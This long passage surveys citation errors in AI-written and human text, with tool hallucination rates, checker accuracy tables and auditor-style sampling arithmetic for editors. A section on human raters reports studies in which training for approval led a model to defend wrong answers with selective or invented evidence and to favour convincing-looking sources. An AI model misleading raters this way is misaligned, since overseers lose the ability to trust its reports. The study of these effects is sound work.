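Legal research tools are a good test of misattribution because they search databases of real cases, so they should rarely invent one. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three commercial tools in spring 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or "misgrounded", meaning that it was right but cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last two columns below are calculated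 from the other two.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 34% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 19% | 50% |

Lexis+ AI looks only slightly more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI when we count incomplete answers, but the gap widens when we leave them out. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each one had more chances to include an error.

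These are shares of answers, not citations, and they include both wrong and misgrounded answers, so they are not rates of misattribution. But many of the wrong answers also misreported a real case. Westlaw's tool, for example, gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

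The tools have changed since 2024, and LLRX's *Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) rightly advises caution with the old figures. It also notes that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Westlaw product. So the problem has not disappeared, but we can't estimate the current rate from one brief.

For scientific questions, the measured rate of unsupported citations depends heavily on who or what checks them. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran four mid-sized open models in systems that write cited answers from scientific papers, then had five automated checkers assess the same answers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with one checker to about 18% with another.

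Small models do worse. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a research agent small enough to run on a personal device left about 42% of its cited claims unsupported, even at its best. An automated checker produced that figure too, and nobody had compared its results on these papers with human judgments.

### How well trained readers agree

Whether a source supports a claim is partly a matter of opinion, which might be why automated checkers disagree, but trained people agree fairly well. Magesh and colleagues had a fourth person, who had not seen the first verdicts, regrade 48 answers. The two verdicts matched 85.4% of the time. Some matches would occur by chance, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 in this test and averaged 0.73 across the seven studies of quotation errors that reported it.

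If two equally good graders make independent mistakes, 85% agreement implies that each is right about 92% of the time. This figure is rough because there were only 48 answers and graders may share the same misunderstandings. It also describes people with expertise, written criteria and time to read the source. A reader without those advantages will probably recognise far fewer misattributed citations.

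Even finding the passage to compare can take a while. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) includes instructions for annotators who check AI research reports. They must first work out which citations belong to a sentence, because the citation marker may be in an earlier paragraph or in a list at the end. They then search the source for several paraphrases of the claim, since the exact words may not appear.

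If checking a statement against its source takes five minutes, a paper with 62 attributed statements would take more than five hours to check. Checking only that its 40 references exist, at a minute each, would take 40 minutes.

### What automated checkers achieve

Goo and colleagues tested their five checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages that people had already labelled.

| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
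|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

The five differ almost entirely in how readily they flag a citation (the criterion). Sensitivity (d′) is between 1.2 and 1.4 for all of them, about the same as for the inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. If 100 of 1,000 citations were unsupported, AttrScore-3B would find 54 of them and wrongly flag 90 others. GPT-4o would find 92 and wrongly flag 486, so an editor checking the flagged citations would have to read more than half of the sources.

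The false-alarm rates are probably lower in ordinary use. A checker that wrongly flagged half of the sound citations would have rated far more than 18% of the citations in the AI answers as unsupported, so the labelled claims must have been harder to confirm than typical ones.

But the checkers also disagreed about which citations in the AI answers to flag. Goo and colleagues measured agreement on flags among three of them and found it was only 0.27 to 0.30. If two editors used different checkers and each checker flagged 100 citations, fewer than a third of those citations would appear on both editors' lists.

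Goo and colleagues propose a way to limit how many unsupported citations go unflagged. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations. The researchers rank them by the checker's support score, from lowest to highest, and flag any new citation that scores no higher than the 90th. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

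The method does not limit false alarms, so a poor checker will reach 90% only by flagging many sound citations. The method also assumes that new errors resemble the 99 old ones. If a newer model makes subtler errors, more of them will get through, and people will have to label a new set.

### Citations as an aid to human raters

Developers have also used citations to help people judge answers during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones raters prefer. A rater who doesn't know the subject may prefer a well-written but false answer, and researching every answer would take too long. Two early projects had the model supply its own evidence instead.

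In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links and save passages as quotes, which it then cited in its answer. The researchers first trained it to imitate people using the same browser. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learned to predict which one they would prefer. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

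Raters preferred these answers to those written by the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Each comparison took about ten minutes, even with the quotes supplied. Nakano and colleagues warned that because raters judged whether the quotes supported the answer, the model had an incentive to pick sources that raters would find convincing, even if other evidence pointed the other way.

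In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind required their model, GopherCite, to back each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page, and software prevented it from altering the text. Raters judged whether the answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. Answers met both standards for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that called for longer explanations. When the model could decline the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

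Both projects largely solved the problem of getting people to look up sources by putting the evidence next to the answer and paying raters to read it. GopherCite also prevented the model from inventing quotes. But Menick and colleagues emphasise that a supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong.

A genuine quote can also mislead a rater who does not see the rest of the page. In one error that Magesh and colleagues found, Westlaw's tool generated the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The decision contains words to that effect, but the court was only describing what the game's owner had announced. A rater who saw only those words would probably have accepted the claim.

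### When raters reward the wrong citations

Later studies suggest that people often reward citations without checking them. For *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing answers from two AI systems with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. The voters were ordinary users rather than trained raters, and answers with more citations may have been better in other ways. But training a model on such votes could easily teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

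*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studies the effects of training a model for human approval. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about long passages or its solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained this way, people approved more of its work, although it was no more accurate. The rate at which they accepted wrong work rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. In the reading task, the model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

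The experiment did not involve links to web pages, and raters with more time might have done better. The result is still worrying for source-checking, because raters who miss certain kinds of misattributed citations can teach a model to produce more of them. The remaining errors would then be harder for people to recognise than those of an untrained model. Developers could measure this risk by including known misattributed citations in raters' work and recording how many the raters accept before and after the model's training.

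## Checking a sample, as auditors do

Checking every reference in a paper takes so long that most people who check any will check only some. Financial auditors similarly can't examine every invoice in a large company, so they examine a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, following written rules.

### How auditors sample

Auditors of US listed companies follow *AS 2315*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). When they test whether a company follows its own controls, such as getting approval for each payment, they first set a *tolerable rate*. This is the highest rate of departures from the control they would accept without changing their plans. It might be 5% or less if they intend to rely heavily on the test, and 10% or more if they have other evidence.

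Auditors also decide how much risk of a wrong conclusion to accept, and a 5% risk means 95% confidence. When they expect errors to be very rare, they can use *discovery sampling*, which AccountingTools' *Discovery sampling definition* describes as a way to check whether a population contains at least one error of a given kind.

For auditors, *sampling risk* is the risk that they would have reached a different conclusion if they had tested everything in the same way. *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling* defines *nonsampling risk* as the risk of a wrong conclusion for any other reason. An auditor may look at a faulty document and not recognise the fault, or may use a test that can't reveal it. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts in a company's books won't reveal debts that the company left out. Similarly, checking only that a cited source exists won't reveal that the citation is misattributed.

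A larger sample reduces sampling risk but does nothing about nonsampling risk.

### What ten checks out of fifty can find

Suppose a paper has 50 references, two of them false, and an editor looks up ten at random. The chance that both false references are among the 40 left unchecked is 40/50 × 39/49, or about 64%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of them is therefore about 36%.

In general, for N references and n random checks,

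chance of drawing at least one false reference = 1 − (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …

with one fraction for each false reference.

The editor also has to recognise what the sample contains. Suppose the editor recognises 70% of the false references looked up. The sample contains exactly one of the two false references 32.7% of the time and both 3.7% of the time, so

chance of finding at least one = 0.327 × 0.70 + 0.037 × (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.26

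The recognition rate for an existence check may be only 70% partly because some fakes have working links. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero found in NeurIPS 2025 papers. At least 29 had an identifier, such as a DOI, that pointed to an unrelated work. An editor who checks only that the link leads to a real paper will miss these.

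| References checked, of 50 | One false reference | Two false references | Two false, 70% recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 19% | 14% |
| 10 | 20% | 36% | 26% |
| 20 | 40% | 64% | 48% |
| 30 | 60% | 84% | 67% |
| 40 | 80% | 96% | 81% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 91% |

If two of the 50 references are false, the editor must look up 39 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is false, the editor must look up 48. If the editor recognizes a false reference only 70% of the time after looking it up, even checking all 50 can't give a 95% chance of catching at least one of the two, because there is a 9% chance of misjudging both.

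### What a clean sample proves

AS 2315 gives the example of an auditor who sets a tolerable departure rate of 5% and finds no departures in a sample of 60. The auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low, because if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain no departures only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046).

The number of clean checks needed is

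n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

which gives 59 for 95% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate. A handy approximation is that n clean checks rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate above about 3/n.

An auditor who finds two or more departures in a sample of 60 may reasonably conclude that the risk is too high, because a true rate of 5% would produce two or fewer departures 42% of the time.

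The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every departure. At 70% recognition, 60 clean checks rule out only rates above about 7%.

This method suits a large pool, such as all the references a journal publishes in a year. But if a checker samples 60 of 1,000 references and finds no false ones, the pool could still contain about 47. Fabricated references are also much rarer than 5%. It takes 299 clean checks to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 1,100 to show that it is below 0.27%, the excess that Yin's team estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025.

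A 5% tolerable rate is far too high for a single paper. An auditor applying it would be right to accept a list of 50 references that included two false ones, because that is 4%.

Ready-made tables have the same weakness. Guidance for auditors on the website of Boğaziçi University includes a table, taken from an international standard, that treats an error rate of up to 4% as acceptable. For a batch of 26 to 50 records, the auditor checks eight and rejects the batch if any is faulty. The list with two false references would pass this test 70% of the time. The guidance also wrongly states that a batch that fails must have an error rate above 4%. A list of 50 with one false reference has an error rate of 2% and would fail 16% of the time.

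### When auditors fall short

According to the text of AS 2315 in force until 15 December 2026, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. Inspections give some reason to doubt that they reliably do.

Each year the PCAOB's inspectors re-examine some audits by large firms. Their most serious category, Part I.A, covers audits in which the firm did not have enough appropriate evidence for its opinion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), inspectors found such deficiencies in 26% of the Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025.

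Smaller firms did worse in 2025, when the rate was 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined that year.

These figures measure how often inspectors found that an auditor had signed off without doing enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right. They are not miss rates, because a deficiency does not necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte. They also probably overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, since inspectors choose audits largely by risk. An author who declares every reference verified after looking up a few has likewise signed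 off without doing enough work.

The fall to 8% may not be a real improvement either. CLS Blue Sky Blog calculates that a drop that large would occur by chance only once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to 14% or 17%. The government had also cut the regulator's budget and replaced almost all of its board. Inspectors may have become more lenient, although the post describes this as speculation.

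An appendix to AS 2315 shows how auditors can use a smaller sample when they also rely on other checks. An auditor might accept a 5% risk that a serious misstatement gets past every check. If the company's controls would miss half of such misstatements, and the auditor's other procedures would miss 30% of those, the sample can have a 33% risk of missing one (0.50 × 0.30 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05). By the formula for clean checks, accepting a 33% risk instead of 5% reduces the number needed from 59 to 22.

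The arithmetic is sound if the other checks work as well as the auditor thinks. Few reviewers open links, so an editor who used the arithmetic to justify a small sample, on the grounds that authors and reviewers had already checked the references, would be relying on checks that mostly never happened. The appendix also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible.

### Eighteen false references or one

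Spot checks work very well on the worst papers. In the *Lancet* audit, one paper had 18 fabricated references among its 30. Three references picked at random would have included at least one of them 95% of the time. Retraction Watch describes how a librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. One random check would have had an 86% chance of exposing that article, and two a 99% chance.

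If a paper has a single false reference among 30, three checks will find it only 10% of the time.

The same number of fake references can be easy or hard to find, depending on how they are distributed. Suppose 18 papers have 30 references each and contain 18 fakes in total. An editor checks three references per paper and, if any is fake, checks the rest of that paper's list. On average, the editor will find about 17 fakes if they are all in one paper, but only about two if each paper has one.

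Most affected papers have only one or two fake citations, but a few papers account for a large share of the total. In the NeurIPS data, 92% of the 53 affected papers had one or two. The other four had between 4 and 13 each, so together they had at least 25 of the 100 fakes. In the computing education papers that Denny and colleagues examined, one paper contained seven of the 30 fakes.

### Random and targeted checks

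An editor who checks the references that look wrong may do better or worse than one who picks at random. Suppose two of 50 references are false and the editor looks up the ten that seem oddest. If each false reference has a 60% chance of being among the ten, the editor will look up at least one of them 84% of the time. If false references look no odder than the others, the figure is 36%, the same as for a random sample. If they look more normal than average and each has only a 10% chance of being picked, it falls to 19%.

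Few fabricated citations are obviously fake. Only two of the 100 in Ansari's study consisted mainly of placeholders, such as an author called "Firstname Lastname", though some others used stock names such as John Smith and Jane Doe.

Choosing which papers to check may be more useful than choosing which individual references to check. The *Lancet* audit found a 57% higher rate of fabrication in review articles than in other papers, and fabricated references are more common in papers by small teams and less experienced authors. But the differences are not large enough to justify skipping the rest, and checking only newcomers would be unfair to them.

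Auditors examine some items individually and sample from the rest. *AS 2315* tells them to examine every item for which they can't justify any sampling risk. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter from a 2017 guide for US accountants, gives the example of a company that bought $2 million of fixed assets, $1.6 million of it in five purchases and the rest in another 400. The auditor might examine all five large purchases and consider sampling the other 400.

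An editor could likewise look up every reference that the paper's main argument depends on, plus a random sample of the others. For the main references, the editor should also check that each source supports the claim it is cited for, since a misattributed citation does the most damage there.

Only the randomly selected part of the sample supports conclusions about the references that nobody checked. An editor who finds three fakes among the ten oddest references can't conclude that 30% of the list is false. The selection must be truly random. Auditors sometimes use *haphazard* selection, which means picking items by hand without a system. *AS 2315* allows this, but ICAS's *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling* reports that the UK's audit regulator found it was used frequently, warned that it could bias samples and recommended random selection. An editor who picks references by eye may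 favour short entries with familiar journals, which are quick to look up. A random number generator avoids this and takes a few seconds.

### Rejecting a document and cleaning one

A spot check can give an editor grounds to reject a paper, since one confirmed fabrication may be enough, depending on the journal's or conference's rules. But it can't make the paper safe to publish. If the editor checks 10 of 50 references at random and corrects only the false ones among them, about 80% of the paper's false references will remain on average.

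ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, applied such a rule in 2026. During final checks, software flagged possible problems in accepted papers, and senior organisers reviewed the flagged citations. They rejected more than 100 papers for citing works that did not exist, according to ACL (2026). The authors had to resubmit through the normal process.

Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it usually rejects a submission if problem references make up more than a small proportion of the list. An editor who finds one problem reference in a spot check doesn't yet know that proportion and has to check the rest of the list to apply the rule fairly.

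Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, defended its one-year bans by arguing that if authors clearly did not check what a language model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (Futurism, *Check Your Work*, 2026). Jessica (2026), in *machine learning research is not serious research*, asks what readers can really infer about the rest of a paper from one hallucinated reference.

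When a random check turns up one fabricated reference, the chance that the same paper contains another is around a half. The NeurIPS counts imply that between 59 and 77 of the 100 fabricated references shared a paper with at least one other. The totals in the *Lancet* audit imply that the share was roughly 37% to 55%.

A fabricated reference reveals less about the paper's methods and results. Manuscripts that arXiv rejects have a higher rate of fabricated references, which suggests that authors who are careless with references tend to be careless elsewhere. But an author who let a chatbot tidy the bibliography may still have run the experiment properly. Dietterich's argument is a good reason to examine the rest of the paper, but a weaker reason to assume that it is wrong.

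*AS 2315* ordinarily calls for auditors to consider the implications more broadly when they discover fraud than when they discover an error. Similarly, it is sensible to check a whole reference list after confirming one fabrication, but not after finding a wrong page number.

This rule adds very little work for existence checks. Suppose an editor receives 100 papers with 50 references each, and two of the papers contain two fakes each. Ten checks per paper at a minute each take almost 17 hours. Checking the remaining references in papers where a fake turns up adds only about half an hour on average, because the editor rarely finds one. These full checks raise the share of fakes found from 20% to 36%, or from 14% to 22% if the editor recognises only 70% of the fakes they check. Software can make a full existence check cheaper. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026)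 puts the cost at about four cents per paper in one large scan.

A full support check of a paper with 50 references would take more than six hours, so an editor could send the paper back and ask the authors to do it. The editor should then draw a new random sample from the corrected version, because corrections can introduce new errors.

Misattributed citations also need a different threshold for rejection. At the rate that Baethge and Jergas estimate for medicine, a typical paper seriously misrepresents its sources in about five of its 62 attributed statements. A random sample of ten statements would include at least one of those five 60% of the time. A journal that checked ten statements per paper and rejected every paper with a serious misattribution would reject most of what it now publishes, provided its checkers recognised the errors. It would have to tolerate a rate above zero and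 ask authors to correct the errors it found.

Spot checks can still deter authors from submitting fakes. Suppose an editor checks ten random references in each paper and recognises every fake among them. An author whose paper has two false references among 50 then has a 64% chance of getting it through, but only a 10% chance of getting five such papers through.

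## Software that flags references for people to review

A spot check leaves most of a paper's references unchecked, but software can look up every one for a few cents. Publishers and conferences have begun using such software to flag suspicious references for people to review.

### How a checker works

The software first has to find the reference list, usually in a PDF, and split each entry into authors, title, venue, year and any identifier. Mistakes at this stage can hide a fabricated reference completely. *HalluCitation Matters* reports that GROBID, a widely used parser, often missed references when a list ran over several pages, and sometimes extracted only about ten from a paper with 50.

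Next, the checker searches for each work. No database covers everything, so most checkers query several. Xu and colleagues built a checker called CiteVerifier for their audit of computer science conferences. It searches the references it has already checked, then a computer science bibliography and Google Scholar, and then the wider web. If it finds no match, a language model parses the entry again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and the search starts over.

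Finally, the checker compares the reference with the closest record. CiteVerifier compares only titles, and flags a reference if the similarity is below 90%, which allows a difference of one or two words in a long title. Other checkers also compare authors and venues. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a tool that scores each field from 0 to 100 and combines them:

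score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

A score of 80 or more counts as "verified", 60 to 79 as "partial" and anything lower as "likely hallucinated". Suppose a reference gives the right title and journal for Okoro and Bell's article on night shifts, but names Harrow and Lindqvist as the authors. It scores 60 for the title, 0 for the authors and 15 for the journal, and the total of 75 makes it a partial match. A checker that compared only titles would pass it.

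Neralla and colleagues tested their tool on the 100 fabricated references that GPTZero had found in NeurIPS papers. It rated 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial matches and 6 as verified. The partial matches had an average title score of 94 but an average author score of 8, so most of them could be identified by their mismatched author names. The test included no correct references, so it doesn't show how often the tool wrongly flags them.

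### How accurate the checkers are

Three comparisons measured both kinds of mistake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers, most of them language models working from memory, on its own benchmark of 2,526 references. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested its own checker against seven others. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five research tools on 104 hand-checked references, 33 of which had problems. All three papers counted some references to real works as false because the details were wrong.

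| Checker | Tested by | False references flagged | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up only | Kim and colleagues | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | Kim and colleagues | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | Kim and colleagues | 97% | 48% |
| CiteAudit's own checker, real manuscripts | Shi and colleagues | 95% | 5% |
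| GPTZero, real manuscripts | Shi and colleagues | 72% | 47% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 55% | 28% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% |

HalRef flagged sound references about as often as false ones, so its flags didn't help tell them apart in this test. That may be partly because it is designed for papers in the format of computational linguistics conferences. The test was also small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document.

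GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of sound references without access to databases and 48% with it, which is surprising because access ought to reduce false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although many real papers are missing from at least one. A better rule is to flag a reference only if every database lacks it or the details conflict.

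They also tried a two-stage system, in which rule-based software decides the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system flagged 99% of false references and 4% of sound ones. They had developed the rule-based software alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real is a poor substitute for a proper search. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models judge 100 references, half of them invalid, the models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than random guessing. Here too, the models may not have had their full search tools. In *CiteCheck* (2026), a system that retrieved records and then had a model compare them was 5.7 percentage points more accurate than the best model judging references directly.

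Models that work from memory also tend to wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate was 41% for papers from 2021 to 2023 and 76% for papers from 2024 and 2025. Newer models than those tested may do better, but any model will eventually be used to check papers that weren't in its training data.

Checkers in HALLMARK had the most trouble detecting real titles listed under the wrong authors and titles that differed from a real one by a word or two. The first kind is common in practice, making up 17 of the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues found. Seven of those 17 also named at least one of the real authors, so a checker that only requires the title and one surname to match would accept all seven.

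The published rates also depend on the prompt and the date of the test. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of sound references in May 2026 and 15% in September, apparently because the hosted service had changed. A conference that tests a checker in spring should test it again before using it in autumn.

### From a clean test to real manuscripts

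Shi and colleagues tested each checker on two sets of references. For the first, they made false references by altering real bibliographic records. For the second, they collected references from real manuscripts and other scholarly sources. With their own checker, 95% of flags were right on the first set but only 75% on the second. With GPTZero, the share fell from 74% to 20%.

Much of this drop occurred because false references made up 41% of the first set but only 14% of the second. When fewer references are false, a larger share of flags will be wrong. Even if both checkers had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, the share of correct flags would have fallen to about 81% for CiteAudit's checker and 40% for GPTZero.

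The rest of GPTZero's drop came from false alarms. It flagged 17% of valid references in the first set and 47% in the second. GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 0% to 48%. The rates probably rose because the references in the first set came from tidy database records, while those in real manuscripts are often incomplete or oddly formatted.

GPTZero found 72% of the false references in both sets. Shi and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that their artificial fakes resemble real ones. But a benchmark also needs realistic examples of correct references. An editor who relied on the first set would expect three in four of GPTZero's flags to be right, but would then find that only one in five were.

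### Why most flags are wrong

Flags are even less reliable in ordinary use, because false references are much rarer than in any of these tests. Suppose 0.3% of 10,000 references are false, close to the rate Yin's team estimated for biomedical papers. A very good checker might flag 95% of the 30 false references and 1% of the 9,970 sound ones. That makes about 28 true flags and 100 false ones, so only about one flag in five is right.

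In general,

share of flags that are right = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the prevalence of false references, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate. When p is small, f matters far more than h. Raising the hit rate in the example from 95% to 100% would add one or two true flags. Raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 4%, about the best in the table, would add 300 false ones, and only one flag in 15 would then be right.

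The checker still saves a lot of time. Looking up 10,000 references at a minute each would take 167 hours, while reviewing 128 flags would take about 21 hours, even at ten minutes each. The checker would fail to flag only one or two of the 30 fakes.

A similar share of flags were correct in Xu and colleagues' audit. CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 references, and a manual check confirmed that 739 of them (29%) were invalid. Another 1,301 were valid references that turned up after a longer search, and 490 were websites, code repositories and other non-academic sources.

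CiteVerifier wrongly flagged about 1,800 of 2.2 million references, or fewer than one in 1,000. The researchers had already removed flags caused by text-extraction errors from that count. Most of the remaining flags were still wrong because confirmed errors were even rarer, at about one in 3,000 references.

To look for misses, the researchers checked 400 of the references that CiteVerifier had passed and found no invalid ones. By the auditors' rule of thumb, that result rules out only error rates above about 0.75%, which would be some 16,000 references in a collection that size. CiteVerifier could therefore have missed many times more invalid references than it found.

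The number of flags in a paper helps to separate true flags from false ones. In *HalluCitation Matters*, the researchers checked every paper that their software had flagged:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

A paper with several flags is more likely to have a real problem than a paper with one, because parsing errors and gaps in databases tend to produce a single flag. If the researchers had checked only papers with at least three flags, they would have checked 168 papers instead of 2,950. But they would have found only 96 of the 295 affected papers, because most had just one or two flags.

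Many false flags have innocent causes that a person can recognise quickly. ICLR (2026) gives the example of authors who translated a non-English title into English. Sometimes the database is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the database, and found that 229 were correct in print but wrong in the database. In one record, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

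Software also can't classify every link. When Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing their own links, 10% to 20% of the links in the final answers remained unclassified, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. For most of a sample of these links, a real browser could open the page or at least show that there was something at the address. A checker should report such links as undecided, because marking them as dead would create hundreds of false flags.

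Even a correct flag may not mean that a reference is fabricated, because people disagree about which errors count. If a real paper is cited with the wrong conference, one editor may call the error a hallucination and another a slip. In HALLMARK, whether such errors count as hallucinations affects which checker ranks first. Kim and colleagues note that each flag is in effect an accusation against a named author, and they recommend treating it as a reason for a person to check the reference.

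### What flags do to the reviewer

Flags should make reviewers better at spotting the fakes among the references they look at. In the example of 10,000 references, only one in 333 is false overall, but more than one in five flagged references is false. A reviewer who often finds fakes has less reason to assume that the next odd reference is harmless, so the prevalence effect should be weaker.

Reviewers may still dismiss a correct flag. A reviewer who has just cleared ten translated titles may clear the eleventh without searching for it. This would be harder to do by reflex if the software showed the closest record beside the reference and marked the conflicting fields.

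Unflagged references are a bigger problem because of *automation complacency*, the tendency to check a machine's work less carefully when it is usually right. In the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues, students who inspected boards after an apparently perfect robot missed more than twice as many unmarked defects as students working alone. The comparisons of reference checkers scored the software's verdicts but didn't test how editors use them, so the size of the effect on editors is unknown.

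It makes sense to trust a good checker on whether a reference exists. In the example, only one or two of the 9,872 unflagged references are false, and an editor would need 165 hours to find them by looking up every unflagged reference again.

Reference checkers compare bibliographic details but not the content of the cited work, so they normally don't flag misattributed citations. The danger is that editors who use them will also skip checking whether the source supports the claim. Labels such as "verified" add to the confusion because a reader could easily think they mean the source supports the claim, so "record found" would be more accurate.

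Suppose, with invented numbers, that a batch of papers contains 20 fabricated and 80 misattributed citations. An editor without software opens and reads one cited work in five, and among those recognises 95% of the fabricated citations and 70% of the misattributed ones. They find about 4 fabricated citations and 11 misattributed ones. With a checker, the editor reviews only the references it flags and finds 18 or 19 fabricated citations but none of the misattributed ones, which are the more common error. The checker still looks like a success because the total rises from about 15 to 18 or 19.

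An editor could avoid this by using the time saved to read the sources behind a paper's main claims, whether or not the software has flagged them.

### Fakes that are already in the database

An existence check assumes that a work listed in a database is real, and that assumption is becoming less safe. Yin's team found references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections the team studied.

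*HalluCitation Matters* gives the example of a Google Scholar entry for a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" by Wei Chen, Arjun Kumar and Lin Yang, supposedly from the 2024 ACL conference. The researchers found no such paper at the conference and none with a similar title anywhere else, yet at least two papers had cited it. An editor who searched for the title would have found an entry that matched the citation's authors, title and year.

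Not all untraceable references come from AI. Xu and colleagues looked for a cited 2018 article on detecting tampered computer chips and found only a Google Scholar citation record. The volume and page numbers did not match the journal's issues for that year. They suggest the article might be an internal or restricted paper.

These entries can mislead software too. CiteVerifier searches Google Scholar and the web, so it could match a fake to an entry that comes from other papers' citations. Yin's team accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title. This rule avoids flagging real but obscure works, but it also accepts a fabricated reference once enough people have copied it. The team's estimates may therefore miss some of the most widely copied fakes.

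Databases also contain errors about real works. *HalluCitation Matters* describes a report on safe exploration in machine learning whose first author, Alex Ray, was missing from its records in both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. A checker that relied on either database, or both, could pass a reference that left Ray out and might flag one that correctly included him.

The best protection is to look for the work itself. A reviewer can open the publisher's page, check that the DOI leads to the right paper, or look in the journal's table of contents. This takes longer than a title search, but it will catch a fake that exists only in other papers' reference lists.

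### Who uses automatic checks

ICLR 2026 has described its process in the most detail. Its checker searched standard databases and the web, and had what the organisers call a "significant false positive rate". Senior reviewers examined the flagged references, then the conference chairs checked every one by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. ICLR also let authors appeal rejections. This process suits a checker whose flags are often wrong, but it takes a lot of the reviewers' and chairs' time.

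ACL's reviewers spotted many non-existent references during review, and the conference rejected those submissions. It ran an automated check only at the final stage, when authors no longer had to be anonymous, and then rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted because of what the check found. Running the software before review would have saved reviewers the time they spent on those papers, but organisers would first need a way to check submissions without compromising anonymity.

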